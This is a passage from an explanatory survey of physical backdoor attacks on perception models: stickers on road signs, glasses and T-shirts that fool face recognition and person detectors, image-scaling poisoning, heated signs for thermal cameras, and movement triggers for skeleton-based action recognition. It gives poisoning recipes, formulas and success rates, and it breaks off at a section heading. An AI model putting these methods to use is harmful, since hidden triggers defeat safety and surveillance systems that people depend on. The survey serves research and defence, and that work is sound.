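# Physical backdoor attacks on machine perception, from action recognition to robots

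## What a physical backdoor is and how it is measured

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally until a particular cue, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. In a physical backdoor, the trigger is something in the physical world, such as a sticker on a road sign or a person bending sideways, that reaches the model through a camera or another sensor.

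Research on physical backdoors dates from 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a road-sign detector that mistook stop signs with a small sticker for speed-limit signs. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) gave face-recognition systems a backdoor that a pair of reading glasses could trigger. Researchers have since tried such attacks on other sensors, and on cars and robots that act on what they perceive.

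### From the world to the output

When a car with automatic braking approaches a stop sign, its camera turns light from the sign into a grid of pixel values. Software crops and resizes the image, a trained model labels it, and other software uses the label to decide whether to brake. In systems that recognise human actions, software often first reduces each person to a moving stick figure of about 25 joints, which becomes the model's input. The model's output for a given input depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training.

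An attacker can intervene at any of these stages. A sticker changes the scene, a beam of light aimed at the lens changes the signal, and malware in the car's computer can change the pixels after capture. Someone with access to the training process can change the weights long before the car meets the sign. A physical backdoor needs both tampering in training and, later, an object or movement in front of the sensor. Most early research assumed a digital trigger instead, a pattern that the attacker pastes into the image file at run time. A digital trigger requires access to the victim's image-processing software while it is running, as Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, while a physical trigger such as a scarf does not.

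An adversarial patch can look like a backdoor trigger to a bystander, since it is also an object that makes a model err, but it works on a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker runs an optimisation to find a pattern that exploits mistakes the model already makes, and must print whatever pattern comes out. A backdoor attacker can choose an ordinary object, because training has tied that object to the wrong answer. *BadNets* drew this contrast in 2017, and *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) names the free choice of natural objects as a main advantage of backdoors.

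A planted backdoor and an ordinary weakness can be hard to tell apart from the model's behaviour alone. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, describes this as a persistent nuisance. The programme's evaluators had to make the test models reasonably robust to adversarial examples, because otherwise a detector might flag an ordinary weakness as a planted one. They also found "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns from its data without any attacker, such as associating cows with grass. Anyone who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much like a backdoor.

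In sensor spoofing, the attacker feeds false signals to the sensor during operation, for example by timing laser pulses so that a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) registers an obstacle on an empty road. The attack can work even if the model is sound, because the measurement is false. With a physical backdoor, by contrast, the sensor accurately records a real feature of the scene, such as a sticker on a sign, and the tampered model produces the wrong output. Some cases are borderline, such as the laser dot used as a remote trigger in earlier work that *FIGhost* (2025) mentions. That attack counts as a backdoor if the camera correctly records a dot on the object and only a tampered model reacts to it.

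### How poisoning plants the rule

The usual method is data poisoning, and the recipe in *BadNets* is still the basic one:

1. Choose a trigger and a target, the wrong answer it should produce.
2. Copy some of the training images and add the trigger to each copy.
3. Label those copies with the target.
4. Mix them in with the clean images and train as usual.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error over all the examples together. The altered stop signs look like the clean ones except for the sticker, so a model must become sensitive to the sticker to fit both. Gu and colleagues found filters that responded specifically to the trigger in the first layer of a network they trained on handwritten digits. The road-sign model had no such filters, but groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present.

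The attacker has two aims. Inputs with the trigger should go to the target, and clean inputs should still get the right answer, since a buyer who tests the model on images of their own would reject one that performs badly. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition*, put both aims into one expression, which in slightly simplified notation is

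$$\max_{T}\;\; \Pr\left[f_{\theta^*}(T(x)) = y_t\right] \;+\; \Pr\left[f_{\theta^*}(x) = y\right]$$

where

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \sum_{x\,\in\, D_{\text{poison}}} L\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\, y_t\big).$$

Here *x* is an input and *y* its correct label, *T* is the operation that adds the trigger, and *y*ₜ is the target. The model *f* has weights θ, and the loss *L* measures how wrong an answer is. The first line gives the two aims. The second is ordinary training, which the victim carries out in this version of the attack. The attacker controls only the poisoned examples and must rely on that training to achieve both aims.

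For the road-sign experiment, Gu and colleagues used a detector that finds signs in a picture and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They had 8,612 images to train it on. As triggers they tried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on a real sign. In digital tests, with the trigger pasted into recorded images, the three models (one for each trigger) classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without a backdoor. In the bomb model, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that the average obscures but that a buyer who checked each class might well notice.

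The physical test was much smaller. The researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. That figure is the model's score for a single answer, but the trade news site SecurityWeek reported it as "95% accuracy", which sounds like a rate over many trials. The photograph showed that a trigger learned from squares pasted into images can work when it is a real piece of paper, but not how often this happens or from what distance. Later groups filmed moving scenes. *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) includes videos in which a detector takes give-way signs for 110 km/h signs and cars for motorcycles.

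### Who is in a position to do it

The weakest attacker only supplies data. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model or the rest of the training set but can add a few samples, such as one dishonest member of a data-collection team. About 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000, less than 0.01% of the data, were enough for a success rate above 90%. Outsiders may also be able to supply poisoned data. Large image collections are often lists of web addresses, and Reese and colleagues describe research showing that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and serve altered pictures to everyone who downloads the collection.

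An annotator can plant a backdoor without editing any images. If some of the pictures already contain a red car, for example, the annotator only needs to mislabel a small share of them. The same people often collect and label the data, and Wenger and colleagues simulated a malicious crowdworker who did both. The worker contributed photographs of 10 people to a face-recognition dataset of 75 people and poisoned a quarter of those photographs. Attacks using five of the six trigger objects still succeeded at least 85% of the time on average.

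An attacker who supplies the trained model, such as a cloud training service or someone who uploads a model to a public repository, has the most freedom, because they can change the training procedure or set the weights directly. The backdoor can survive retraining by the customer. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored American traffic-sign model on Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A network retrained from a model without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

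It matters which of these attackers an experiment assumes. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found in *BadDet+* that poisoned data alone did not reliably plant backdoors in object detectors. Their stronger attack adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the model still recognises an object that carries the trigger. Someone who only contributes photographs could not add this penalty, because it requires control over training, which a supplier of models would have.

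Attacks also differ in how the altered examples are labeled. In a dirty-label attack, like the one in *BadNets*, the labels are false, and a person who looks at a stop sign labeled "speed limit" can see the mistake. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so their labels look correct. This is stealthier but harder to carry out, because the model can learn the class from its ordinary features without relying much on the trigger. To counter this, the attacker can add slight noise that makes those features harder to learn. The attacker computes the noise on a surrogate model, which stands in for the victim's model because the attacker can't access it.

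### What the numbers mean

Four measures recur in this literature. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean performance is how well the backdoored model does when no trigger is present, and it must be compared with the performance of a model trained without the backdoor. False activations are cases in which the backdoor activates without the intended trigger.

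In their skeleton experiments, Zheng and colleagues used a public dataset of 56,880 recorded movements in 60 classes. They poisoned 1% of the training portion, which was fewer than 569 sequences, by adding a sideways bend and changing the labels to the target class, "drink water". One of the models they trained on this data had a success rate of 92.49% in the digital test. Its accuracy on clean sequences was 90.83%, against 90.78% for the same model trained on clean data, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor. When they tested the attack on real people recorded with a depth camera, the success rate dropped to 77.81%.

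Poisoning rates are easy to misread. The same paper gives rates of 30% to 90% for clean-label attacks, but these are shares of the target class. With 60 classes of equal size, 90% of one class is 1.5% of the whole training set. A high percentage can also be a small number of images. Wenger and colleagues poisoned 25% of their training data in their main experiments, but their whole collection held 3,205 photographs.

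A success rate on its own proves very little, since a broken model that labeled every input "drink water" would score 100%. When Wenger and colleagues used earrings as the trigger, one type of network reached 85% success, but its accuracy on clean photographs fell to 63%, compared with 99% to 100% for models without a backdoor. Nobody would deploy a face-recognition system that gets more than a third of faces wrong. Some of the measured success is also due to chance. With only ten people to choose from, models without a backdoor assigned about 10% of the triggered photographs to the target. An object can also lower accuracy just by covering part of what the model needs to see. The yellow square in *BadNets* cut the accuracy of a detector without a backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%.

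An attack's success rate can also be misleading for object detectors, because a detector may draw two boxes around the same object. Dunnett and colleagues re-tested BadDet, an earlier attack meant to change an object's label. On one detector it succeeded on 99.45% of triggered objects, but the model still detected 75.94% of them under their true label. A car using that detector would have received both a stop sign label and a wrong label for the same sign. Their own attack had nearly the same success rate, 99.28%, and left only 2.78% of the true detections in place.

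A model can perform well on clean test images and still have false activations, because those images may contain nothing that resembles the trigger. In the digit experiment of *BadNets*, the trigger was a bright spot in the bottom right corner, and the researchers first checked that this corner was dark in every clean image. Nobody can check in advance everything a deployed camera will record. Suppose, for illustration, that a surveillance camera with the sideways-bend backdoor records 10,000 clips a day, that somebody leans over to reach for a bag in 1% of them, and that half of these movements are close enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor. That makes 50 false "drink water" reports a day, and somebody would probably investigate. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (2024) found accidental activation by unintended objects or classes to be a limitation of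 its attacks. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, describe a backdoor that responds to one pair of glasses and ignores a different pair. *FIGhost* notes that a physical trigger left in place affects every target indiscriminately, so the attacker has little control over when it works.

### Why digital triggers fail in the world

A digital trigger is identical every time, down to the pixel, and a model can come to depend on that. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained networks on small images with a 3-by-3-pixel square in one corner. The attack's success rate was 100%, but moving the square by two or three pixels brought it below 50%, and darkening the square also cut it sharply. Flipping the image left to right, which puts the square in the opposite corner, reduced it to about 1%.

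A camera cannot reproduce a trigger with that precision. The sign gets larger in the image as the car approaches, and the sticker looks like a narrow strip from the side. Sun and rain change its colour. Printed colours also differ from those in the file, and glossy material may reflect the sky. Movement triggers vary even more, because people bend at different speeds and to different angles.

The remedy is to include such variation in the poisoned data. Li and colleagues randomly flipped, shrank and shifted their poisoned images during training, and flipping and shrinking then no longer protected the model. They also printed a handful of triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The backdoor trained with variation worked on all of these photographs, while the ordinary one failed. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) scales the trigger with the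 object to imitate distance, and trains against simulated physical disturbances. Zheng and colleagues drew the duration and angle of each inserted bend from a range. *DETOUR* (2026) states that a practical trigger for object detectors must be printable, work anywhere in the picture, and survive changes of scale and field of view.

How well digitally made poison carries over to real objects is still somewhat unclear. Wenger and colleagues pasted pictures of sunglasses and bandanas into training photographs and found that the real items triggered the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones. For road signs, Dunnett and colleagues report that earlier attacks with synthetic triggers transferred poorly. The results may differ because the faces were mostly close to the camera and looking straight at it, while signs appear at many sizes and angles.

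A physical test is only as informative as the conditions it covers. *Dangerous Cloak* (Ma et al., 2022) varied movement, distance, angle, lighting and trigger deformation across 19 videos with about 11,800 frames. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so this is closer to 19 trials than to 11,800.

### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

No physical backdoor attack on a deployed system is publicly documented. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers of any kind, physical or digital, are "not currently being seen in the wild". They had run their programme's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This evidence is limited, because the same report describes how detectors miss backdoors and how methods that work on one type of model often fail on another. An untriggered physical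 backdoor would also leave no incident to report.

Related kinds of sabotage have happened. People have uploaded models that run malicious code on the computer of whoever loads them, and spammers have tried to shift what Gmail's filter counts as spam. According to a Chinese news report cited by Reuters, an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, sabotaged the training of its models. None of these cases involved a hidden trigger, but in each, someone had the kind of access to a model or its training that a backdoor attacker would need.

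## Glasses, clothing and heat: triggers worn in front of a camera

Face recognition is an obvious target for a physical backdoor, because the attacker can wear the trigger. An employee might put on a certain pair of glasses so that a door camera identifies the wearer as the chief executive.

### Accessories on the face

Chen and colleagues tried this with real sunglasses and reading glasses. They photographed five friends wearing each pair from five angles, for a total of 50 photographs. To see whether the trigger would work on a new face, they tested one person at a time and kept that person's photographs out of the training data. The poisoned training data consisted of the 20 photographs of the other four people in the same glasses, plus up to 180 other faces with a faint image of the glasses blended in, all labeled with the target's name.

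The results varied a lot from person to person. With 40 poisoned images, the sunglasses made two of the five people pass as the target in every test photograph. The other three did not reach that rate even with 200. The reading glasses worked less well, although with 80 or more poisoned images each person passed as the target from at least one angle. Each person had only five test photographs per pair of glasses, so one photograph changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

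The two pairs may have differed because they cover different amounts of the face. In digital tests with faintly blended glasses, attacks using 57 poisoned images succeeded more than 90% of the time with purple sunglasses, but only 7.25% of the time with a large pair with thin black frames. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model learns the sunglasses more easily because they change a larger area around the eyes.

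Wenger and colleagues ran a much larger physical test. They photographed 10 volunteers with a phone, indoors and outdoors, and collected 535 pictures without an accessory and 2,670 with one. The seven accessories were coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The researchers then retrained the last layers of three face-recognition networks on data with 25% of the images poisoned, using each volunteer in turn as the target. The table gives the average attack success rate, with accuracy on clean photographs in brackets.

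| Accessory | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 98% (90%) | 96% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (92%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (93%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 95% (97%) | 81% (94%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 98% (94%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 58% (89%) | 85% (63%) |

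Only the earrings failed on all three networks. When 40% of the training images were poisoned, their success rate on VGG16 reached 80%, but clean accuracy fell to 75%. Wenger and colleagues concluded that the earrings failed because of their position. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the answer showed that the networks relied on the centre of the face, even in photographs with earrings. Size does not explain the failure, because the tattoos were about as small and worked on at least one network.

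To check this, they edited the images to move the triggers and trained new models. On VGG16, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with an earring in the middle of the face. Moving the sunglasses down to the neck lowered the success rate from 99% to 81%, and doing the same with the bandana lowered it from 98% to 72%.

The DenseNet results complicate the explanation. With the trigger at the neck, the attack success rate on that network was still 95% for the bandana and 100% for the sunglasses, but clean accuracy dropped to 64% and 82%, respectively. The researchers think that when a network makes little use of an off-face trigger, it instead ties the target's name to facial features of the people in the poisoned photographs, and then gives that name to people who are not wearing the trigger. Part of the high success rate would therefore come from the network giving the target's name too often.

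The on-face triggers also worked in some less controlled conditions. The bandana had a success rate of 95% in new phone videos shot in a different setting from the training photographs. Success rates for the sunglasses and the bandana both stayed above 95% when the researchers added their volunteers to a dataset with up to 500 people. Four defences they tried did not reliably detect the attack.

False activation was a bigger problem for the attacker. Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers in 26 other accessories, including masks, scarves and headbands, and more than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. Only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever set off the sunglasses backdoor, but this selectivity depended on three volunteers who wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs. The networks could learn from those photographs that glasses alone did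 not indicate the target. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time.

This may also be why Chen and colleagues recorded no false activations from other glasses. Their training data came from YouTube videos of more than a thousand people, many of whom presumably wore glasses. An attacker can get the same benefit by adding correctly labeled photographs of similar objects. Wenger and colleagues did this with five other bandanas, which greatly reduced false activations but did not eliminate them.

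### Poisoned photographs that look clean

A photograph of one employee in sunglasses labeled with another employee's name is easy to spot. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* describes an attack in which the poisoned photographs are correctly labeled and contain no sunglasses. The attacker chooses a source, who will wear the trigger, and a target to impersonate, then adds slight noise to some of the target's photographs.

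The most effective way to compute this noise, gradient matching, starts from what the attacker would do with false labels. Photographs of the source in sunglasses, labeled as the target, would push the model's weights in a certain direction during training. The attacker looks for noise that makes the target's own, correctly labeled photographs push the weights in nearly the same direction:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; 1 - \frac{g_{\text{poison}}(\delta)\cdot g_{\text{attack}}}{\lVert g_{\text{poison}}(\delta)\rVert\;\lVert g_{\text{attack}}\rVert}$$

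Here δ is the noise, *g*ₐₜₜₐcₖ is the gradient (the direction and size of the push) from the falsely labeled photographs, and *g*ₚₒᵢₛₒₙ is the gradient from the noisy ones. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the expression reaches zero when they point the same way. When the researchers enlarged the noise to make it easy to see, it had roughly the shape of the trigger.

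The tests used 21,238 photographs of 10 volunteers with seven accessories. The attacker altered 10% of the target's photographs, or about 1% of the whole dataset if each person had a similar number. When the noise could change each pixel by up to 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, the sunglasses worked 97.8% to 100% of the time across all five pairs of source and target, but noise of that strength leaves visible artefacts. With a limit of 8 steps, the success rate ranged from 0% for one pair to 98% for another. At that limit, a penalty that kept the noise smooth raised the rate for a third pair from 51.9% to 97.8%.

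For comparison, the researchers tried simply adding correctly labeled photographs of the target in sunglasses. This failed completely for four of the five pairs. It worked 81.5% of the time for the fifth, probably because that target wore similar eyeglasses in some of the clean photographs.

The best accessory depended on the pair of people. For one pair, a face mask reached 93.7% and a fake beard 71.1%; for another, the beard reached 97.8% and the mask 58.5%. Earrings reached only 10.8% and 1.6%, respectively. The attacker needed to know the architecture of the victim's model, an assumption that Chen and colleagues did not make.

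Only the source should be able to set off this backdoor, but other people sometimes do too. Before the researchers added a correction, the model misidentified other volunteers wearing the trigger or a similar object as the target in 12.5% of cases for the fake beard and 13.9% for the sunglasses. The correction lowered these figures to 3.9% and 2.5%. It made little difference when the source wore lookalike objects, which set off the beard backdoor about half the time.

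*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) puts the trigger in the lighting instead. Phone cameras commonly record an image line by line, so a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice leaves coloured stripes across the picture. If the victim registers their face under such a lamp, the system stores a striped photograph under the correct name. The attacker later stands under a similar lamp and tries to pass as the victim. This worked up to 88% of the time in simulation but only up to 40% with real lamps and phones, even with three attempts. Some of the systems compare a new photograph with the stored one and never retrain the model. An attack on these systems is not strictly a backdoor, because it alters the stored photograph and not the model.

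### Making a person vanish

An object detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object it finds and gives it a class, such as "person", and a confidence score. People annotate its training pictures by hand with boxes and classes. The annotation for a picture of a cyclist might have two lines, one for the "person" and one for the "bicycle", each with the class and four numbers for the position and size of the box.

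To make the detector mislabel the cyclist, an attacker changes the word "person". To make the detector miss the cyclist, the attacker deletes the whole line containing that word and leaves the bicycle's line in place. Training then treats the cyclist's part of the image as background. If the attacker does this only for people in a particular shirt, the detector learns to ignore anyone wearing it.

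The trigger for this backdoor in *Dangerous Cloak*, by Ma, Al-Sarawi and colleagues, was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear that cost about $3.50 online. They filmed three volunteers in this shirt and in black and yellow versions with the same bear, and drew boxes around everyone not wearing the blue one. This produced about 500 poisoned images, roughly 3% of the training data. The rest came from a standard collection of 14,041 annotated pictures.

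They tested four detectors. Three of them, YOLO-V3, YOLO-V4 and CenterNet, are one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes in a single pass. These three missed the wearer in about 98% to 99% of frames on average across the main test videos. The attack was weakest indoors, where YOLO-V3 missed the wearer in 82.87% of frames in one video. Outdoors, the rates were mostly 100%, with people walking up to 10 metres away. In two further videos of a crowded canteen, where most people did not know about the experiment, the wearer went undetected in every frame. On images without the trigger, the backdoored detectors performed about as well as detectors without the backdoor.

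Bad light and distance mattered more for an earlier YOLO-V3 model, which averaged 85.88% and reached only 58.17% on one video of an outdoor basketball court. The researchers then added 50 more poisoned images, taken in dim light and from farther away, which raised the average to 97.88% and the result on that video to 100%. An attacker who knows where the camera will be could collect suitable pictures in advance.

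The bear has to stay in the camera's view, whereas radar can pick up a metal reflector hidden under clothing. In one video, three people walked away from the camera, and the detectors found all of them. Ma and colleagues left this video out of their averages because the trigger was not visible. They also note that in other videos the detectors found the wearer whenever the bear turned out of sight. In one of these, the wearer turned in a full circle, yet the attack's success rate against CenterNet is 100%, so the count presumably leaves out the frames in which the bear was hidden. To cross a monitored yard unseen, someone would have to keep facing the camera or print the bear on both sides.

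The rates also depend on what counts as vanishing. Researchers compare a predicted box with the correct one by the ratio

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the two boxes overlap}}{\text{total area that the two boxes cover}}$$

which is known as intersection over union. Ma and colleagues counted a success when it was below 0.5. By this rule, a person whose box covers only the head and chest has vanished, although a car that received this box might still brake.

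The fourth detector, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them. Poisoned data alone hid the wearer in only 14.26% of frames on average. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the detector training on a random sample of the many background regions in each picture, which rarely includes the one with the person in the blue shirt.

They got around this by changing the training procedure. They marked regions around the wearer as background examples, so that the detector trained on them often. They also added a penalty that pushed the network to represent a picture with the wearer similarly to the same picture with a grey block in the wearer's place. The average success rate rose to 94%, but someone who only supplies data could not make either change.

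This backdoor may still work, though less often, after a company downloads the model and retrains it. Ma and colleagues retrained their CenterNet model to recognise elephants and stop signs as well. The attack's success rate fell from 98.95% to 78.54% on average, and to 52.56% in the video where it worked least often.

### Hiding the wearer in a resized photograph

Anyone who checks the annotations can notice that a person has no box. *TransCAB* (2022) gets around such checks by exploiting the way detectors shrink images. A photograph may be several thousand pixels wide, while a YOLO model might take an input of 416 by 416 pixels. Common shrinking methods compute each pixel of the small image from only a few pixels of the large one. An attacker who changes just those few pixels can make a photograph show one scene at full size and another after shrinking.

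The attacker starts with a small picture *T* of several people, one of whom wears the trigger shirt. They also make a larger copy *S* of the same scene with that person removed by a photo-editing tool. They then look for the smallest change Δ to the large picture that makes it shrink to the small one:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \text{scale}(S+\Delta) - T \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

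The constraint keeps every pixel of the shrunken picture within ε of *T*. Anyone who checks the large photograph finds a correct box around each person in it, but the detector trains on the shrunken version, which contains an extra person with no box.

The small picture *S* should show the same scene with the wearer removed, so that the remaining boxes still fit it. When the attackers used an unrelated photograph as *S*, the boxes no longer lined up with objects in the picture. The wearer still vanished, but so did other people and often bicycles, which would quickly reveal the attack.

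Poisoning only 20 of 14,041 images (0.14%) gave the attack an average success rate above 80% on YOLOv4 across 16 real videos. The rate depended heavily on which images were altered, ranging from 58.99% to 94.26% for randomly chosen sets. The better sets mostly showed the wearer from the front and covered the different scenes more evenly. Three sets chosen for these traits reached between 89.95% and 94.26%.

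The attacker must know the shrinking method and the input size, but both are often default settings. YOLOv4 has three common input sizes, so about 60 images would cover all of them. Knowing the detector also helps. The same 20 poisoned images gave the attack a success rate of 95.19% on YOLOv4 but only 36.08% on CenterNet. Poisoning 0.5% of the training data, about 70 images, raised the rate to around 98% on both.

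*TransCAB* also includes an attack that makes the detector label the wearer as a dining table. The attacker replaces the person in the large photograph with a table and draws a correct box around it. The attack worked best on Faster R-CNN, with a success rate of about 93% using 20 images, while CenterNet stayed below 80% even with 0.5% of the data poisoned. In *Dangerous Cloak*, by contrast, Faster R-CNN was the hardest to attack. The difference is probably because the wearer now has a box and so counts as an object rather than background. Faster R-CNN trains on a more even mix of objects and background than the one-stage detectors do, so it learns more from each mislabeled object.

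### Heat as a trigger

A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so it works at night and in smoke. Its images are grey and show little texture, so a coloured pattern hardly appears in them, and a useful trigger must differ in temperature from its surroundings. Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, attacked car detection with a heated sign that stands near the car rather than being worn.

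They first measured how temperature translated into brightness on their camera and fitted the curve

$$p = 1.4221 \times 10^{-4}\, T^4 - 15.476$$

where *p* is the brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 255, and *T* is the temperature in degrees Celsius. By this formula, a surface at 26.6 °C has a brightness of about 56, and one at 36.8 °C about 245. This let the researchers simulate a warm sign in existing images by adding a plain grey block.

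For the real trigger, the researchers compared insulating cotton, plastic sheets and electric heaters, and chose a heater because they could control its temperature best. The heater and a signboard together cost less than $5, and a remote control could switch the heater on without a passer-by noticing any change. A distant sign fills fewer pixels, so in the simulated images they scaled the block to the car's bounding box.

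The attack has two versions. The sign affects only the car next to it in one version, and every car within a certain distance in the image in the other. Either version can make the detector label cars as people or miss them.

In digital tests on a YOLO v5 detector with 20% of the training images poisoned, the single-car attack succeeded up to 98.21% of the time at making the detector label cars as people, and 98.54% at making it miss them. For mislabeling, the rate was still 85.33% with 2% poisoned but fell to 52.83% with 1%. Temperature affected clean performance more than attack success. A block of medium grey, close to the brightness of many ordinary objects, worked 97.78% of the time, but the detector's score for finding people in clean images fell by 10.4 percentage points. The attack on all cars within a set distance also lowered the score for people, by 31.8 points at a radius of 300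 pixels in images 640 pixels wide, but by only 1.1 points at a radius of 150 pixels.

Yin and colleagues also wanted to turn the backdoor on and off by changing the temperature. At first, signs outside the chosen temperature range still triggered it more than half the time. They fixed this by adding correctly labeled training images of signs outside that range, much as Wenger and colleagues had done with other bandanas.

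To test the single-car attack physically, the researchers placed signs next to some of the cars in a car park and drove through it with a thermal camera on a vehicle. One model was trained to respond to a cool sign, at 26.6 °C or below. Of the cars it would otherwise have found, it missed 98.38% when they were next to a cool sign, but only 8.69% when the sign was at 36.8 °C or above. A model trained to respond to a hot sign missed 95.65% of the cars next to a hot sign and 9.42% of those next to a cool one.

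For the other attack, they placed a fixed camera and sign at a traffic intersection and in a car park. The success rate was 94.32% to 97.85% for cars inside the chosen radius and 5% to 7% for cars outside it. The radius for a hot sign was 600 pixels in images 1,420 pixels wide, so the sign could affect much of the scene.

These rates probably overstate how well the attack would work elsewhere. The researchers appear to have trained and tested on frames from the same recordings, with the same cars and backgrounds, and in the fixed-camera scenes the sign never moved. The T-shirt test was harder in this respect, because the people wearing the trigger in the test videos did not appear in the training data.

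### From pasted triggers to real scenes

The T-shirt attacks used footage of real people wearing the shirt. Many other attacks on detectors paste a trigger into existing images, which is much less work. *DETOUR* helps explain why pasted triggers carried over to real objects in face recognition but often did not on road signs.

In the baseline tests, the attackers targeted DETR, an object detector that uses the transformer architecture to relate all parts of an image to each other. They always pasted a small patch in the same place during training, then tried it at other places across the image. One version of the attack was meant to make DETR label every object in the picture a "person". It succeeded 85.23% of the time with the patch in its original position, but 4.45% of the time on average over all positions. Across the six versions of the attack, success rates ranged from 85% to 100% in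 the original position and from 4% to 58% on average.

Size had a similar effect. In a separate test, a patch succeeded 87% of the time at its original 50 by 50 pixels and less than 10% of the time when shrunk to 10 by 10, as it would appear from farther away. A backdoor can therefore score almost perfectly in an evaluation that always uses the same position and size, even if it would rarely work in front of a real camera. This matters less in face recognition, because software usually crops the picture to the face first, so glasses always appear in about the same place.

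*DETOUR* uses a mug as its trigger. The attackers photographed it from many angles and pasted it into the training images at random sizes and positions. This raised the average success rate over all positions by a reported 70.81%. The attackers had to control the training process and poison 30% of the training images to get objects mislabeled, or 70% to make them go undetected. The tests across positions were digital, whereas on a real table a hand or shadow might cover part of the mug.

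The T-shirt's near-perfect results on one-stage detectors seem to conflict with *BadDet+*, in which poisoned data alone was unreliable. This may be because the shirt covers a large part of the person and the videos show it from at most 10 metres away, whereas a sticker on a distant road sign may be only a few pixels wide. Faster R-CNN mostly kept detecting the wearer until the attackers changed its training, which agrees with *BadDet+*.

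The thermal study counts a car as successfully mislabeled if a box labeled "person" matches it, even if a second box still has the label "car". Its successes may therefore include the double labels that *BadDet+* found in an earlier attack. Its results for vanishing cars do not have this problem, because success there means that no box matched the car.

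## Body movements as triggers: skeleton-based action recognition

A blue T-shirt can trigger a backdoor only if the model receives a picture of it. Many systems that recognise human actions discard the picture early and keep only a stick figure, or skeleton. Clothes, backgrounds and lighting then matter much less, which is useful in surveillance and patient monitoring. An attacker therefore needs a trigger that appears in the skeleton, such as a movement.

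Zheng and colleagues built the first backdoor of this kind, which they call the Physical Skeleton Backdoor Attack. In their opening example, a poisoned model labels anyone who bends sideways as saluting. If someone aimed a gun while bending sideways, the system would record a salute.

### From a person to 25 points

A depth camera such as Microsoft's Kinect V2 sends out infrared light and measures how long it takes to return, which gives a distance for each pixel. Software finds the person in this distance map and estimates the 3D positions of 25 joints, including the head, the wrists and several points along the spine. In one frame from *KINECAL 1.0.3*, a public set of skeleton recordings, the head is 65 cm above the base of the spine. The left hand has the tag "inferred", which means the camera didn't have a clear view of it and the software estimated its position from the rest of the body.

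One frame therefore consists of 75 numbers, while a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has almost 200,000. The classifier turns a sequence of these frames into the name of an action, such as "drink water". Many classifiers treat the joints as points in a network and the bones as links between them. Each layer combines information about a joint with information from its neighbours and from the same joint at other moments, so later layers can respond to patterns such as a hand rising towards the mouth. Zheng and colleagues attacked two classifiers of this type, CTR-GCN and INFO-GCN, and a transformer called Hyperformer.

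The 75 numbers contain no information about colour or texture. A sticker on a shirt is also less than a millimetre thick, so it leaves the distance map almost unchanged and the skeleton practically the same. A sideways bend, by contrast, changes the coordinates of most of the upper body for a second or more. The classifier generally has to be sensitive to such changes, because they distinguish one action from another.

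A sticker could still have an effect if its material disrupted the distance measurement. It could also matter in systems that get the skeleton from ordinary video. These systems find the joints with a trained model called a pose estimator, which receives the sticker's pixels, and an attacker could put the backdoor in that model.

### Adding a bend to a recording

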